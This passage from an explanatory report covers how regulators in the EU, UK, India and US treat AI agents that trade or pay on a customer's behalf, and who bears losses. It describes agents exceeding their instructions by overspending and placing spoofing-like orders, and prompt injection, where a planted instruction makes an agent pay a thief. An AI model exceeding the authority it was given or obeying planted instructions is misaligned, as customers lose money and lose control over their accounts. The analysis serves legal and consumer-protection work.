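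The rule does not require anyone to test or approve a particular algorithm. Once a broker has approved a customer's account, the customer can replace one AI model with another, and the rule does not require the broker to approve the new one.

It also covers only securities, so it does not apply to futures orders at NinjaTrader. A retail broker that passes its customers' orders to another firm may not have market access itself. In that case the duty falls on the other firm, which knows even less about the customer and her agent.

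### The European rule on trading algorithms

The closest legal equivalent to an authorisation gate is in RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). It sets detailed, binding rules for investment firms that use algorithms to trade, under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and markets.

| Stage | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, and check that it works with the exchange's systems |
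| Sign-off | Have a person chosen by senior management authorise its use |
| First use | Set limits in advance on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues |
| Changes | Have a designated person authorise any substantial update, and record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it |
| Every year | Review every algorithm and the approval process, and test the systems at twice the busiest level of the past six months |
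| Emergency | Be able to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |

The European Commission explains the first-use limits by saying that a firm should start with cautious limits and watch a new algorithm more closely, even if the algorithm has already worked well on another exchange. This approach resembles the rising limits for private investors.

The emergency requirement also means that a firm must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. This would be difficult if two agents shared one key.

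RTS 6 lets each firm decide how much evidence it needs before approving an algorithm. The sections on testing and sign-off set no minimum trial length or maximum error rate, and they do not require the person who signs off to be independent of the people who built the algorithm. A firm could comply after a short, easy trial, although it would have to defend that choice to its regulator.

A firm that buys an agent from another company remains fully responsible for meeting regulatory requirements. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the firm must also be able to suspend the algorithm without the seller's consent.

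#### How the rule applies to AI

In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing on algorithmic trading for the national authorities that enforce these rules. ESMA calls it a "nonbinding convergence tool", so it shows how supervisors are likely to read RTS 6 but adds no new requirements.

Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary of the briefing, explains that if software decides the timing, price or quantity of an order, the system may still count as algorithmic trading and fall under the rules, even when a person authorises the order before it goes out. A firm therefore can't assume that transaction approvals replace the sign-off. RTS 6 exempts software from its testing requirements only if the software makes investment decisions that people then carry out by non-automated means. An AI model that recommends Ford shares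 to a trader, who then phones in the order, would probably be exempt, but one that fills in the order for the trader to approve with a click probably would not.

Under ESMA's approach, as Macfarlanes explains, a firm must also test again after any change that could affect how the system behaves, how risky it is or whether it complies with the rules. Several small changes can together trigger the same requirement. A new AI model would almost certainly require another test, and a rewritten prompt often would too.

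#### Why a customer's own agent may fall outside

A private investor is not an investment firm, so RTS 6 places no duty on her. It is less clear whether RTS 6 places a duty on her broker.

A firm that offers "direct electronic access" lets a client send orders to an exchange under the firm's own trading code, and is responsible for what the client does with that access. But EU law generally excludes ordinary online brokerage, because the customer can't control the exact fraction of a second at which her order reaches the exchange. The exclusion would normally also cover a customer whose AI agent sends requests to a broker's MCP server.

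The duty could also fall on the broker. According to Macfarlanes, ESMA considers that if one party's algorithm starts an order and another party executes it, the executing party has to comply. If only one of them is an investment firm, that firm is responsible. Read literally, this could require a European broker to test and authorise every agent its customers connect, each with its own model and prompt, which no broker could do for 100,000 customers. ESMA's example involves an algorithm that a foreign company supplies to an EU firm, so ESMA may not have had private investors in mind. A broker that plans to offer agent connections in the EU should ask its regulator before launch whether the duty applies.

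### Whether the EU AI Act requires human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. It also lists automation bias among the things overseers should understand.

Trading agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk systems. Macfarlanes reports that ESMA confirmed this in its briefing and noted that the classification is subject to annual review. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* adds that a trading system that meets the Act's definition of AI must still comply with any other parts of the Act that apply, which may include transparency duties.

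Payment agents seem to fall outside Article 14 as well. The financial uses on the high-risk list are evaluating people's creditworthiness, and assessing the risk and setting the price of their life or health insurance. An agent that pays bills does none of these, though one that decides whether someone gets a loan would probably be covered.

Even if the list grew, Article 14 would not necessarily require an authorisation gate. A company could meet it by giving overseers a clear display and a stop button, without running a simulated trial or requiring a person to approve live access.

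### The UK and India

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires a designated person to authorise an algorithm. In its 2025 review of trading firms, the FCA added no new rules, as Charles Russell Speechlys noted, but warned firms to expect continued scrutiny under the existing ones.

The FCA has taken a similar approach to private investors' agents. In July 2026, Finance Magnates reported that the regulator's review of AI in retail finance relied on existing rules. By then at least ten brokers had connected agents to live customer accounts, and no regulator had written a framework specifically for the practice.

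India regulates private investors' own trading programs more directly. A February 2025 circular from its securities regulator, SEBI, requires brokers to use two-factor authentication for customers who trade through an API. An investor who writes her own program must also register it with the exchange, through her broker, if it sends more than ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges. An AI agent that needs several seconds to choose each order would rarely reach that rate, so most such agents would not need registration. The two-factor check is a manual step, but it confirms only the customer's identity and does not test whether her agent is ready to trade.

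### What US regulators advise

FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, suggests that firms developing agents "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions, and how to restrict them. FINRA does not recommend an answer to any of these questions. In January it also invited firms to describe how they were approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

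FINRA's report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. The practices it suggests include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and "no reach into trading, payment or account-modification systems" (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*).

The last suggestion goes further than an authorisation gate, because a firm that followed it fully would never let the agent trade. But it is one of several safeguards a firm can choose from. It also seems to concern agents that firms use in their own business, such as one that summarises documents and doesn't need to place orders. It doesn't fit well with the built-in trading agents that Robinhood now supplies to customers.

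FINRA's binding Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. FINRA could not punish a firm just for rejecting a suggestion in guidance, but if something went wrong, it could cite the suggestion as evidence that the firm knew about a risk and did too little about it.

The SEC has taken broadly the same position. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, concludes that the existing duties of brokers and investment advisers apply to agents. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), the SEC chairman rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime. Speaking for himself rather than the Commission, he said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy".

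That principle works well when a broker builds an agent and offers it to customers. It is harder to apply when the broker supplies the account, an AI company supplies the model, and the customer connects the two. The personal blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) asks which of these parties "deployed" the agent.

### The lawmakers' letter to the SEC

Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked Atkins much the same question in a letter dated 23 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The letter contains 13 questions and asks for written answers by 31 July.

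Three of the questions directly concern authorisation gates. The lawmakers ask whether the SEC has required or recommended safeguards such as funding limits, order-size limits, trade approval procedures, transaction logs and a process for customer disputes. They ask whether a customer's decision to use an outside agent reduces any of the broker's legal duties. They also ask what liability AI developers face when their agents trade for private investors.

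Other questions cover the risks that many similar agents will trade in the same direction at once and that agents will act on planted instructions or false information. The last question is whether the SEC has enough legal power to address these issues or needs Congress to act.

The SEC had not answered publicly by 13 August, according to elmerdata.ai, and no public answer seems to have appeared since. Its silence is weak evidence of its views. As the blog points out, the letter is a request with no legal force, its signatories belong to the minority party, and agencies often answer such letters late, privately or not at all. Meanwhile, brokers' own terms cover much of what the SEC has left unanswered.

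### What Robinhood's terms do

Robinhood treats a trade by a customer's agent as the customer's own investment decision, and its disclosures state that she assumes "all risk for trades executed by AI agents". LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, describes these terms in detail. Robinhood does not guarantee that an agent's output is accurate or suitable, and makes the customer responsible for monitoring her positions and checking that the agent works as she intended. Miczulski, in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, notes that Robinhood classes connected agents as third-party tools it does not control.

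Under these terms, the customer's authorisation is both a safety decision and evidence the broker can use to show that she knew an AI would trade and accepted the consequences. If the agent spends $2,000 on Ford shares when she wanted to spend $200, Robinhood can point to her decision to create the account, fund it and connect the agent, without having to show that she wanted that particular purchase.

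The terms allocate losses between the customer and Robinhood, but they cannot release Robinhood from duties the law imposes on it. If Robinhood caused the loss, for example by filling one order twice, the customer would have a better claim, because the agent ordered only one trade. US brokers usually require customers to take disputes to arbitration. Arbitrators often give no reasons, and their awards do not bind later panels, so even many such cases might not settle the general question of who bears the loss.

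LexBlog reads the clause about risk as suggesting that the customer would also answer for any laws her agent breaks, but a private contract can't decide that. Suppose her agent places large orders and cancels them before they are filled, which may move the price. In futures markets this is illegal "spoofing" if the trader meant to cancel the orders from the start. The customer had no such intention, and it is unclear whether software can have one in the legal sense. The futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reminded firms in December 2024 that existing law applies to AI but did not address this problem.

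It is also unsettled whether an agent that chooses trades for a private investor is giving investment advice under US law. If it is, the developer, the broker or a firm that licenses the software may have to register as an adviser.

### Whether an agent's payment counts as authorised

Payments from US bank accounts come under a different rule, Regulation E. It protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, such as those a thief makes with a stolen debit card. It does not cover business accounts or transfers made mainly to buy securities through a regulated broker. It therefore would not cover the mistaken Ford purchase, but it could cover a mistaken payment to a plumber.

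Who bears the loss depends largely on whether the payment was authorised. If an AI agent sends $2,000 from a customer's bank account and the payment was unauthorised, a customer who reports it promptly normally loses no more than $50, and the bank bears the rest. If the payment was authorised, the customer bears the whole $2,000 unless the recipient returns it.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. This generally excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave the means of access, such as a card and PIN. If she lends her card to a friend to withdraw $200 and he takes $2,000, she is liable for the full amount, and for any later withdrawals he makes until she tells the bank that he no longer has permission.

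An agent resembles the friend, since the customer gave it access and it exceeded her instructions. But Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A bank could answer that the agent is only a tool, so the customer initiated the payment herself, or that she gave access to the company that runs the agent, which is an organisation. The customer could reply that neither she nor any person with authority from her initiated a payment of $2,000. The regulation's text does not settle which of them is right.

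| What happened | The bank's best argument | The customer's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread $200 as $2,000 | She gave it access, and it exceeded her instructions as the friend did | The exception covers people, and no person with her authority chose to send $2,000 |
| A planted instruction made the agent pay a thief | Her own agent sent the payment, using access she had given it | The thief caused the payment and had no authority from her |
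| A thief copied the agent's credential and sent a payment himself | Weak, since she never gave the thief access | The thief initiated the payment without authority |
| The agent bought the wrong shoes, which she kept | She benefited from the purchase | Weak, for the same reason |
| The agent paid someone after she had disconnected it in the AI program | She had not told the bank | She had already withdrawn her permission |

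The hardest case is prompt injection, where a scammer plants an instruction that makes the agent send money. US regulators treat a payment as unauthorised when a scammer tricks a customer into revealing her login and then uses it himself, but generally not when he persuades her to send the money herself. With prompt injection, the scammer never gets the login and the customer never sees the request. Her claim seems stronger than that of someone who sent the money knowingly, because nobody on her side had a chance to notice the fraud. But a bank that sees a valid credential and a normal-looking request can't easily tell the two kinds of payment apart.

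A separate rule for credit cards also limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Under that rule, use is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A customer who gives her agent a card number may find it hard to argue that a shop should have known the agent lacked permission.

The last row of the table implies that a customer who shuts down a payment agent should tell her bank in writing, and keep a copy, instead of relying on the disconnect button. Until the bank knows, it can argue that her earlier consent still applied.

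#### What the record of consent should contain

A broad consent usually helps the bank or broker, because a customer who approved "payments" has arguably agreed to a $2,000 transfer to a stranger. She is better protected if she approved only "up to $200 a month to this plumber", which clearly excludes that transfer.

Under Regulation E, however, a narrow instruction to the agent may not be enough to protect the customer. If she lends a friend her card for one purchase and the friend spends more, she still has to pay. A limit helps her much more if the bank knows about it and has agreed to enforce it. If the bank then lets $2,000 through a $200 limit, her complaint is about the bank's mistake and doesn't depend on what she told the agent. She is therefore better protected if she sets limits on the bank's or broker's own screen where she can, and saves a screenshot on the day she gives the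 agent access.

In Europe, strong customer authentication gives banks a clearer record of consent for each payment, but an AI agent that controls the customer's phone and has her PIN can produce the same record without her involvement.

### Who should carry the duty

Lawmakers who wanted to require an authorisation gate would have to decide who is responsible for it. LexBlog predicts that the developer, the platform and the user will dispute who is responsible when an agent causes harm, and compares this to the years of litigation over whether developers of crypto software are liable for how people use it.

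#### The broker

Every order passes through the broker's systems, so the broker can stop it whatever the agent does. Brokers already run checks before orders reach the market, so adding a limit that the customer chooses should cost them little. They can also spread losses across millions of customers. The House letter partly reflects this view, because its signatories worry that brokers will use disclaimers about third-party agents to avoid providing protections that customers reasonably expect.

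But a broker can't see what the customer told her agent. An order for $2,000 of Ford shares looks the same whether she wanted it or not. If brokers had to refund every trade that a customer later disowned, some customers would keep the winning trades and blame the agent for the losing ones. Brokers would probably respond by charging more for agent access or ending it.

A narrower duty avoids this problem. Regulators could require the broker to make the customer set a spending limit on the consent screen before she approves live access, and to refund any trade that exceeds it. NinjaTrader already shows optional limits at that point, so it would only have to make one of them compulsory. The broker could compare the order with the amount she entered, so nobody would need to work out what she had meant.

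#### The customer

The customer chooses the agent, writes its instructions, decides how much money to risk and keeps any profit. If she types $2,000 when she means $200, neither the broker nor the developer could have known it was a mistake. Making her bear that loss gives her a reason to check her instructions and start with a small balance.

It is less reasonable to make her bear losses from faults she could not have found. She cannot inspect the AI model, and people in experiments often approved bad actions even when they could see the evidence. Green's objection that human oversight can shift the blame applies here too.

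#### The developer

Only the developer can correct a fault in the model itself, and it may see that fault in thousands of accounts while each customer sees it once. A private investor choosing between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, would have had no practical way to find out for herself how differently they treat repeat charges. The House letter also points out that AI companies have so far worked largely outside securities regulation, although their systems make or enable investment decisions.

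Developers can argue that they sell general-purpose models and don't control the prompt, tools or limits around them. A model that works safely with a $200 cap may lose a lot of money without one. If a customer runs an open-weight model on her own computer, the developer may not know she uses it to trade. A duty on developers makes more sense for products they advertise for trading or payments than for every model someone could connect to a broker.

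The March purchase of Ford shares shows how a divided duty could work. If the customer typed the wrong amount, she would bear the loss. If she had set a $200 limit with the broker and the broker accepted a $2,000 order, the broker would bear it. If the agent misread a clear instruction and she had set no limit, she might have a claim against a developer that sold the agent for trading. To prove it, she would need the original instruction and the broker's record of the order.
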